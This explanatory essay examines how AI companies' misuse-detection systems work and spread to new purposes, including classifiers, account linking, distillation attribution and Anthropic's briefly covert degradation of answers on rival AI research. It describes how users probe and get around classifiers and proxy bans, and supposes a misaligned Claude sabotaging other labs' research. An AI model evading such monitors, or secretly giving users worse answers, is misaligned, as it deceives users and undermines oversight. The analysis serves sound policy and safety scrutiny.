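# When AI Companies Use Misuse-Detection Systems for Other Kinds of Enforcement

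## How AI companies detect misuse, and what counts as function creep

Companies that sell access to large AI models monitor how people use them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run automated filters over their traffic, analyse suspicious accounts, have staff read flagged conversations and close the accounts of users who break the rules. A misuse-detection system is this whole process of finding harmful use and acting on it, including the records the company keeps afterwards. In 2025 both companies strengthened their systems because they feared a model might soon help somebody make a biological weapon.

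In 2025 and 2026, companies also used such systems to stop competitors from copying their models, block customers from banned countries, and identify users whom they then reported to the police. Courts and governments, meanwhile, demanded chats that the companies had stored. Function creep is the usual name for the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified building it, without a fresh decision that the new use is acceptable. Not every new use is function creep. Some have a strong safety case, and the law requires others. Some of the tools also caught spammers before anyone used them to detect weapons-related misuse, so their original purpose needs to be identified carefully.

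### One request through the system

In May 2026 a Claude user wanted help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, focusing on how easily it spreads and how well it escapes the immune system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the case, which went through nearly every stage of the company's misuse-detection system.

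A classifier stopped the request first. This is a separate automated model that scores a request or reply as belonging to a prohibited category. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company makes its classifiers from Claude models, either by giving them instructions or by training them further, and can run several at once, each detecting one type of harm. For uploaded images, software turns each image into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with the fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists similar tools: classifiers, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), hash-matching and blocklists.

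A flagged request is not always refused. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions behind the scenes that steer Claude's reply. It can also fall back to a less capable model to handle the request. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this fallback for biology questions put to Claude Fable 5. In the chikungunya case, the classifier simply blocked the request.

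Classifiers sometimes flag harmless conversations and miss harmful ones. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a paper about a tool that groups large numbers of conversations by topic, compared classifiers' flags with a Claude model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The two agreed fairly well across topic clusters, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, perhaps because a résumé is full of personal details and so resembles an attempt to track somebody. They also flagged programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They missed conversations too, catching only 31% of those in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Because the comparison relied on another model's ratings, it would not have revealed errors that the classifiers and the Claude model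 shared.

A filter that reads everything has to be fast and cheap, and slower tools go over the traffic afterwards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes heavier "offline" classifiers that search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Other abuse is invisible in any single message. A request to click a button on a website could come from a developer testing a page or from a click farm cheating advertisers, as Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, pointed out in February 2025. Their method works in layers:

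1. A model condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a summary of a few hundred.
2. A model then reads hundreds of those summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing the exchanges that best represent it.
3. The report includes a harm rating, and staff use the rating to choose what to read.

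Staff compared the first layer's summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% of them accurate enough to decide whether there was harm. The researchers also told the summarizer to flag plainly harmful behaviour that its specification didn't list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

The clustering tool, also called Clio, works across users instead of within one account. When Anthropic uses it for research, the company hides small clusters to protect privacy. In safety investigations, it drops that protection and links results back to individual accounts, with access limited to a small number of authorized staff. One search turned up many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The *Clio* paper notes that no single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic removed the accounts because they were acting together.

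That last step depends on account linking, which means using payment, network, timing and other metadata to infer that separate accounts belong to one actor. This can be done without reading any conversations. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a North Korean group known for spreading malware through fake job offers opened four Claude accounts in October 2024, using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already published. Automated checks closed two of the accounts immediately and the group abandoned the others, all before anyone had typed a prompt.

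In the chikungunya case, the classifier had blocked every exchange, but Anthropic's investigators kept investigating because the application listed a military research institute as the site of the work. They found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and hid their location by routing traffic through the United States. Its developers were using Claude through resellers and fake accounts.

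Human reviewers usually get involved around this point. At OpenAI, trained reviewers see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer review or find a violation. Anthropic wrote in the *Clio* paper that it took no automated action based on a cluster alone. Not every sanction goes through human review, though, as the North Korean accounts show.

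The sanction may be a warning or a ban. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and it lets users appeal. Banned users can still return. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days of the May 2026 ban, and within weeks was working from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. This gives companies a practical reason to keep records of whom they have removed. Enforcement cases can also expand what a company is able to detect. After a separate North Korean case, in which workers used Claude to hold remote jobs under false names, Anthropic improved its tools for storing known signs of an attacker and matching them against activity on its platform. After an extortion case, it began building a classifier for that type of crime.

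Finally, the company may tell others what it found. Anthropic shared the chikungunya findings with other AI labs and government authorities, and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people.

### What the companies built the systems for

The strongest evidence for a narrow original purpose dates from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a tier in its policy of tightening safeguards as models grow more capable. The safeguards included classifiers that read inputs and outputs in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the new measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN". Anthropic adopted them as a precaution, without having established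 that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them.

According to the accompanying safeguards report, the classifiers were meant to stop people with a basic scientific education who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and who would therefore want a jailbreak that worked on almost any question. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get access without the filter. Anthropic also saw a security advantage in applying the classifiers to few applications, because fewer people would have a motive to break them. If that is right, each added target gives another group of users a reason to look for a jailbreak, and any they find may also help someone seeking a weapon.

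A month later, OpenAI announced its own plans in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It had placed monitors on every product that used its most advanced models. When a biology exchange looked unsafe, the system blocked the reply and started an automated review, and people stepped in when needed. Users could lose their accounts for misuse, and in "egregious cases" OpenAI might notify the police. Anthropic's policy likewise listed escalating to law enforcement, and keeping logs for that purpose, as examples of what a safeguard plan might include. So when a company reports a suspected weapon maker and hands over the relevant chat, it is using the system as its designers described it in 2025. A complaint of function creep has to concern a different kind of user or a different use of the record.

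Many of these detection methods are older than these documents. By December 2024, Anthropic was using Clio to find coordinated spam, sexually explicit role-play run through automated accounts, and people reselling access to Claude in violation of the company's terms. Before that year's US elections, its staff had searched for political misuse, and most of what they removed was ordinary campaign material that the company's rules prohibited. Internet companies had been matching image hashes against known child abuse material for years before ChatGPT and similar assistants appeared.

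Function creep is usually described as a spread from severe harms to lesser ones, but hierarchical summarization expanded in the opposite direction. Anthropic introduced it to watch for spam, fraud and unforeseen harms when it let Claude operate a computer in October 2024. Sumers and colleagues reported that the company later began extending it to advanced cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Few people would object to that extension, but it is as much a change of purpose as an extension from weapons to spam would be.

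The 2025 classifiers and OpenAI's biology monitors were built to guard against bioweapons, but account analysis, human review and bans were not. Anyone who alleges function creep therefore needs a baseline: a particular component, the purpose its owner gave for it, and a date. For example, Anthropic was removing resellers in 2024, months before it switched on the weapons classifiers, so a reseller who lost an account in 2026 was not the victim of a repurposed bioweapons system. The complaint would be stronger if the company had caught the same reseller with a classifier introduced to stop weapons work.

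### How the list of harms has grown

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the misuse it has disrupted, which roughly show how the stated range of its enforcement has widened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the March edition, described four main cases: a political influence operation for hire, a scheme to collect leaked passwords for security cameras, a recruitment scam, and a novice writing malware. The August 2025 edition covered only cybercrime and fraud, including the North Korean workers, whose wages helped their government evade sanctions. The September 2026 edition covers seven areas.

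| Harm area | March 2025 | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scams and fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Influence operations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Surveillance | No | No | Yes |
| Biological misuse | No | No | Yes |
| Conventional weapons development | No | No | Yes |
| Distillation | No | No | Yes |

The table shows what Anthropic chose to publish, which is a weak guide to what it was monitoring. The August 2025 report included no biology cases, although the biology classifiers had been running for three months. Anthropic mentioned in the March 2025 report that it had left out other activity, and it described the 2026 cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. The categories are also loose, since the camera scheme of March 2025 could count as surveillance. More capable models also attract more kinds of abuse, which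 may partly explain a longer list.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a normal technique when the owner agrees, but a disputed one when it breaks the provider's terms. The other six areas mostly put outsiders at risk, such as hacked companies, defrauded users and dissidents under watch, whereas in distillation the company doing the monitoring is also the one whose product is being copied. Anthropic argues that the public is at risk as well, because its safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

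### Function creep and purpose limitation

In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. A system's proper activity is what it is rightly there to do. A change is transformative if it alters the kind of thing the system does, rather than making it better at the same thing. It is imperceptible if it happens in steps so small that none seems to call for a decision. It is contestable because people who accepted the old activity have not necessarily accepted the new one.

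In a simple example from the AI Now Institute, an employer installs a system to control who may enter a workplace and later uses it to track attendance. The data are the same and the software barely changes, but the system now serves a different purpose. Koops also asks why writers call some expansions creep when they might have called them innovation. He argues that the word, though hostile, is useful for pointing out a change in kind that had looked like more of the same, and for calling for a debate that nobody had held. On that reading, a charge of function creep raises the question of whether the new use is acceptable but does not settle it.

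Kornweitz argues in *Function creep* that algorithmic systems are multifunctional by construction, so creep is how they normally work, and understanding a change in one requires looking at who holds power over it. The argument fits AI monitoring well. A classifier is a language model plus a set of written rules and examples. After the discovery of a new jailbreak, Anthropic could retrain a classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, though deploying it might take days. Those figures are for improving a classifier against its existing target. A new target needs new rules and examples, but the company already has the pipeline, the reviewers and the power to ban. Adding one takes so little engineering work that the company can do it without first stopping to ask whether it should. I think Kornweitz is right that these systems often have no single original function,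 but a company can still either add a purpose openly or let one slip in.

European data protection law has a more exact tool. Purpose limitation is the rule that a company may not use data collected for one stated purpose for another that is incompatible with it. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that conflicts with them. A new purpose is not automatically unlawful. Under Article 6(4), unless the person has consented or a suitable law provides for the new use, the organisation has to weigh whether the two purposes are compatible, and the article lists what it must take into account:

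- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, with extra care for sensitive categories and criminal records;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The legal test and Koops's concept can lead to different conclusions. Purpose limitation starts from the company's stated purpose, so a company that told users from the outset it would process their chats to enforce its terms can readily answer many complaints. Anthropic wrote that its safety use of Clio was consistent with its terms and contracts. That is relevant to whether the use is lawful, but it does much less to show that users understood what they had agreed to, or that a rule against resale justifies as much scrutiny as a rule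 against nerve agents. The GDPR also protects only personal data, so it has little bearing on a filter that weakens a model's answers regardless of who is asking.

Five questions follow from these two sources, and they can be put to any extension of a misuse-detection system.

1. Who is the new target? A weapons filter that learns to recognise a new route to the same weapon has kept its target. One that begins to catch business rivals has not.
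2. What data does the company use? The text of one flagged request reveals less than a year of conversations, and payment records or an identity document reveal different things again.
3. What does the company do to the user? A fallback costs a mistakenly flagged résumé writer a slightly worse answer. A report to the police could cost far more, so an error rate that is tolerable for the first may be intolerable for the second.
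4. Who benefits? It may be the public, the user, a government or the company itself, and often it is more than one of them. Article 6(4) does not list this factor, but it matters to anyone judging a safety argument that a company makes for a measure that also protects its revenue.
5. Whom did the company tell or ask? Creep in Koops's sense depends on a change that people did not notice, so a public announcement before the change counts for more than a clause in the terms of service.

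The answers are mixed for the 2024 bans on resellers. Anthropic identified people who were breaking a commercial rule through traffic patterns across several accounts, and removed them. The bans clearly benefited the company, which wants customers to buy from it directly. They also had a safety benefit, because a reseller hides who is sending the requests. One relay that Anthropic exposed in 2026 served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic gave notice by forbidding resale in its terms and describing the bans in a published paper. It did not ask for permission, which would have meant giving customers or an outside body a chance to refuse.

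## Claude Fable 5: classifiers extended to copying and rival AI research

Anthropic caught the resellers of 2024 by analysing their traffic. In 2025 it strengthened its classifiers against weapon makers. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also began using classifiers against people who copy Claude or use it to build rival models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone. It gave a small group of vetted cyberdefenders the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

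### Three announced classifiers and a fourth restriction

The launch announcement listed three areas that Fable 5's new classifiers covered. The cybersecurity classifier flagged a broad range of offensive work, from writing exploits to moving through a victim's network. The biology and chemistry classifier flagged most requests in those fields, because Anthropic preferred to release the model quickly with an overly broad filter and narrow it later. The third classifier flagged distillation, which Anthropic feared could spread AI nearly as capable as the best available. When any of the three flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

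Some kinds of work triggered the classifiers far more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Mythos 5 scored 88%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%, so the safeguards removed most of Fable 5's lead over the older model. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same, at 80% and 80.3%.

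Under a new rule introduced with the release, Anthropic would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including that of business customers. It promised to delete nearly all of the data afterwards, to log every time a person looked at it, and not to use it for training or for any purpose unrelated to safety. The strength of that last promise depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. The company listed measures against distillation among its safeguards, so the wording would not clearly stop it from searching stored traffic to find competitors.

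The system card ran to 319 pages, and it disclosed a fourth restriction that the launch announcement had not listed. This one concerned "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were the pipelines that prepare and run a model's initial training, the infrastructure for spreading training across many machines, and the design of specialised AI chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, and the user would not be told. It would keep answering, less effectively. This is covert degradation, the deliberate weakening of a model's answer without telling the user, and Anthropic named three ways of doing it:

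- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it works, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest of the model alone, which makes it cheap to produce a variant that is worse at one kind of task.

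Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected little change in the model's behaviour apart from weaker help with building frontier models.

That precision was hard to achieve. According to the revised card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the launched version did not raise its measures of distress, which is reassuring about one side effect but doesn't show how accurately the intervention separated frontier AI work from the programming around it.

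### The objections

Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, spotted the passage on the day of the release. His app sorts search results with a model he trained himself, and in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) pointed out that ordinary software companies now do a lot of work that only AI labs did five years ago. If Claude gave him bad advice about his sorting model, he could not tell whether Claude was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden rule had applied. Anthropic's examples described much larger projects than his, but the company had drawn no clear line, and a developer whose work fell outside the restriction had no way to confirm it.

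Within hours, better-known researchers also objected. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected their reactions for Fortune. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and had recently led work at the research institute AI2, said it was appalling to lose, in an underhand way, access to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies hype safety to excuse monopolistic behaviour.

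Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering anyone else who tried. He argued that the frontier would therefore keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the model would become somewhat less capable for people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease when they reached the AI part of their work.

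Neyshabur's complaint is plausible because the code for training a large biology model on many machines can closely resemble the code for training a language model. Anthropic maintained, however, that its filter was narrow and should spare the vast majority of AI research. Anthropic had also advertised this sort of science. Its launch announcement described how Mythos 5 designed and trained a machine-learning model that identifies cells with the same role in distantly related species. The model outperformed one published in *Science* while being 100 times smaller. That project was probably too small to count as frontier development, but the owners of a larger one might well have worried that theirs would.

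Lambert made the fullest case in his Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to filter cybersecurity and biology requests, and thought the company was intellectually consistent in doing so openly, but asked why AI research had no similar visible classifier. He argued that if Anthropic really regarded rival development as a safety problem, it would not have released the model with such an obscure safeguard in that area. He concluded that the company had mixed reasonable safety policies with tactics for entrenching its market position.

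### The reversal and its price

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, a day after the release. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card. Flagged requests about frontier LLM development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

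Anthropic's developer team also explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the fallback notice stops appearing. To withstand that, a classifier has to flag many harmless requests similar to the ones it is meant to stop, and building it takes time. A hidden safeguard doesn't show people whether a request triggered it, so the company could target it narrowly and release the model sooner. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would therefore mean more false positives for a while.

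Probing is a real problem, and some users were soon swapping advice, perhaps jokingly, on how to get research past the filters by avoiding words such as "improve". Still, the explanation supports part of Lambert's criticism. Attackers can also probe the cybersecurity and biology classifiers, and Anthropic had done the extra work or accepted the extra false positives for those before launch, but not for rival AI development.

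As thezvi argued, secrecy also spreads the harm beyond the flagged requests. If users suspect sabotage whenever they get an odd answer about machine learning, a hidden limit on 0.03% of requests may do more damage than an open fallback on ten times as many. The numbers were only illustrative, but Ready's complaint shows how the harm spreads. He had no evidence that the restriction had ever affected him, but he could no longer rule it out.

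Hidden limits are also harder to correct, because the users best placed to find mistakes don't know the limits have been applied. After the reversal, Anthropic asked users to report mistaken fallbacks, through feedback buttons or an appeal form, so that it could tune the classifiers. While the measure was hidden, the claim that it had a low false-positive rate rested entirely on Anthropic's own estimate.

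Lambert credited Anthropic with quickly making a change that addressed one of his main concerns, but he thought the company had not fully repaired the trust it had broken. According to thezvi, Ball was disappointed that Anthropic hadn't known better, but considered its other safeguards crude and basically necessary.

### Does the restriction reduce a danger or protect a market?

Making the fallback visible settled how Anthropic would enforce the restriction, but not whether it should restrict rival AI research at all. Anthropic's main argument for the restriction is that recent models can speed up the development of their successors. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it was concerned about accelerating AI development overall, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. It particularly feared helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards.

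Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A contract mainly restrains people who intend to honor it, and Anthropic argued that a classifier also stops those most willing to break it. According to thezvi, the company later clarified that it was thinking mainly of foreign adversaries, against whom contract terms and account bans achieve very little.

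The card contains some evidence that the model would help a rival, from two tests of engineering tasks close to the ones the restriction covers. In one, Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small language model by an average of about 70 times, compared with 33 times for Opus 4.8. In the other, it made a kernel, a low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip, run 431 times faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup on that test with 40 hours of human effort.

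Yet the same document concludes that Mythos 5 is below Anthropic's threshold for dangerous automation of AI research. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, and the help it gave them fell well short of doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic can consistently treat the model as too weak to cross the threshold and too strong to share with rivals, though thezvi saw a tension between these positions. The threshold is very high, and a model could save a competitor months of engineering without replacing any senior researcher. But holding both positions limits how large a danger Anthropic can claim to be averting.

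The size of the benefit also depends on what a blocked rival can use instead. The fallback still provides Opus 4.8, a strong engineering tool, and the rival may have a good model of its own. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 83%, just behind Fable 5. The gap was much wider on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a test built from changes to real software projects, where Fable 5 scored 29.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. Blocked rivals therefore lose a valuable tool, but the loss is likely to matter less to a well-funded lab than to a small group that relies on buying access.

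Howard objects to the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively in its own research and reported that it meaningfully accelerated the work. A restriction that exempts the company with the strongest model can have only a limited effect on the overall pace of AI development, but it can help that company stay ahead. This makes the world safer if the leader is more careful than its competitors. Anthropic does publish long risk assessments and allow outside testing, but it is comparing its own carefulness with that of its competitors, and it benefits from judging itself more careful.

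The restriction also fits a commercial purpose better than a safety one. The ban in the terms covers competing models however careful their developers are. In cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic has ways to let vetted users past the filters. If safety were the only aim, it could offer the same to AI developers whose safeguards passed an outside review. The card, in a section on the first version of the restriction, calls the measures "competitive use safeguards".

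Anthropic has one safety argument that does cover careful rivals. If Claude had harmful goals of its own, it might sabotage research at another AI company, where Anthropic has far less ability to monitor it. The risk is smaller if fewer frontier developers rely on Fable 5. Anthropic counted its restrictions on such use as a moderate mitigating factor, though it already judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low. The argument was hard to reconcile with covert degradation, because a Claude that secretly gave rival researchers worse answers on Anthropic's orders would look to them much like one that did so for its own reasons.

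The restriction probably contributes modestly to safety, though nobody outside the company can measure how much, and it plainly helps Anthropic compete. Goldman noted that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Declining to help competitors is not improper, and thezvi, who condemned the secrecy, defended the restriction itself on those grounds. Ball's charge would have been weaker if Anthropic had presented the restriction as a commercial rule with some safety benefit.

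This case also comes closer to function creep than the reseller bans did. Anthropic described Fable 5's classifiers as its earlier ones extended with extra coverage, so a technique it had strengthened against weapons now enforces a ban on competition. Anthropic disclosed the change the day it took effect, but in one passage of a very long document, and the measure was designed so that users would not notice it. Koops's word "imperceptibly" fits that first version well, but fits the visible fallback much less.

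### The rules since June

Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned at the start of July from a suspension connected with US export controls. Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives the rules that applied in autumn 2026 to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and now includes all four restrictions in one list.

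| Category | At launch on 9 June 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Charge if blocked before any output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Visible fallback | Visible fallback | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Visible fallback | Visible fallback, on a narrower range of requests | Yes |
| Distillation | Visible fallback | Visible fallback | Yes |
| Frontier LLM development | Covert degradation | Visible fallback | Yes |

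The distillation category includes attempts to extract the reasoning summaries Fable shows users. For frontier LLM development, the article still mentions training infrastructure and AI chips, and adds kernels for certain non-standard chips. It calls this a narrow set of tasks, though it describes the safeguards in general as intentionally broad.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. For developers using the API, a block ends the request unless they have set up a fallback.

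The largest change has been in biology. On 7 August Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted internal and external experts, and produced new training data. Everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic had warned in June that false positives would rise for frontier LLM development, but did not estimate by how much.

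When a classifier stops a request before Fable has produced any output, the customer pays nothing if the category is cybersecurity but still pays if it is biology, distillation or frontier LLM development. Anthropic says it charges for these requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge follows from the decision to make fallbacks visible. If attackers can learn something about where the boundary lies from every notice, charging for each attempt makes that information more expensive.

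Honest users also pay when the classifiers block their requests. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request that included 200,000 tokens of code would cost $2, before any discount for text already stored. If Opus then answers, Anthropic charges separately for that answer, with a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into a second model. These charges are small for one question but could add up for a company running automated agents all day.

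Anthropic justifies charging in those three categories by saying that they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. That ranking shows that the cybersecurity classifier had the highest rate, but not how often the other three were wrong. It also depends on what the company counts as a mistake. In its biology announcement, Anthropic defined a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. A vaccine researcher's virology question is within that scope, however harmless the research, so if it falls back, that doesn't count as a false positive. By the same reasoning, an academic designing an AI chip with no plan to compete with Anthropic could be blocked and charged without the block counting toward the error rate.

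Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and verification programmes for organisations that need fewer restrictions in those fields. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how flagged questions in both fields go to less capable models. These descriptions do not establish whether Anthropic has changed or dropped its rules on distillation and frontier LLM development. The summary at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also singled out biology and cybersecurity, although the help article shows that all four categories applied to that model.

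It is harder to establish how unusual this is among AI companies. thezvi argued that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, for instance by training its models to avoid sexual or violent material. That is a fair point about secrecy in general, but thezvi's argument includes no example of OpenAI or Google detecting AI research and deliberately weakening the answers. Training a model to avoid certain material also gives every customer the same model, so people can learn its limits by comparing results, whereas Anthropic's first version would have given some customers a worse model than others while letting them believe it was the same one. The idea of covertly altering answers has outlasted that version, since government agencies have advised companies to do it as a defence against distillation.

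## Distillation campaigns: monitoring used to identify and name competitors

Anthropic was looking for distillation well before it released Fable 5. In February 2026 it publicly accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

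To make the accusation, Anthropic first had to recognise that many ordinary-looking requests belonged to a copying campaign. It then had to use its monitoring to identify the competitors running the campaign and, in some cases, their staff.

### How a provider recognises distillation

Most of the tasks that distillers send to a model are things any customer might ask for. Anthropic's example is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. One such prompt would not suggest distillation, but Anthropic grew suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all drawing on the same narrow skill.

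Even the volume can look normal on any one account. The February figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a developer with a busy coding agent could reach in a few days. Similarities between accounts are more useful signs. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing, as if to balance load across them.

The content of the prompts matters too. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces the scores needed to train another model by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good answers). It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Copiers especially want this reasoning, because a model learns more from it than from a summary. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that in Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on Claude Opus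 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, while a model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

OpenAI looks for much the same behaviour. According to Semafor, it uses machine learning and human review to find users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

Honest customers also do some of these things. A university group that tests models will send thousands of nearly identical prompts and score the replies, and a software company may generate synthetic data to test its own product. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic defined illicit distillation as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. Heavy use alone doesn't meet that definition, so the company also needs evidence that the use is covert, most of which comes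 from account linking.

Classifiers help detect distillation, using the same system that blocks requests for malware. In a developer guide for Fable 5, Anthropic lists "reasoning_extraction" alongside "cyber" and "bio" among the labels a blocked request can carry.

### Tracing the campaigns to companies and people

Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of the February exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions, which it based on internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

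Anthropic wrote that it had used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the lab, and that metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. With MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw the operators redirect nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

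Anthropic has a good operational reason to find out which company is behind the accounts. It doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs used proxy services that resell access, and these services replace accounts as fast as Anthropic closes them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic said in September that it tries to connect suspicious proxy traffic to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation.

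Identifying a researcher is more intrusive, because it connects an account to a person's life outside the service. Anthropic did not publish the researchers' names. It also did not explain what the "request metadata" contained, so readers can't judge how strong the matches were or how much the same records would reveal about an ordinary customer. Comparing account records with public profiles would work just as well to identify a journalist who uses Claude under a pseudonym.

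Anthropic might identify the wrong people, and this is a more serious worry than the weak complaint of researchers who were identified after using fraudulent accounts to copy a product. Proxy services often run on login credentials stolen from legitimate companies and mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so an innocent company's account can appear in a campaign. The February post gives conclusions and describes the methods, but it doesn't include enough of the underlying records for an outsider to test the conclusions.

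### The September figures, and whose conversations Anthropic saw

By September 2026 Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies.

| Company | February 2026 disclosure | September 2026 disclosure | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
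| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given | |

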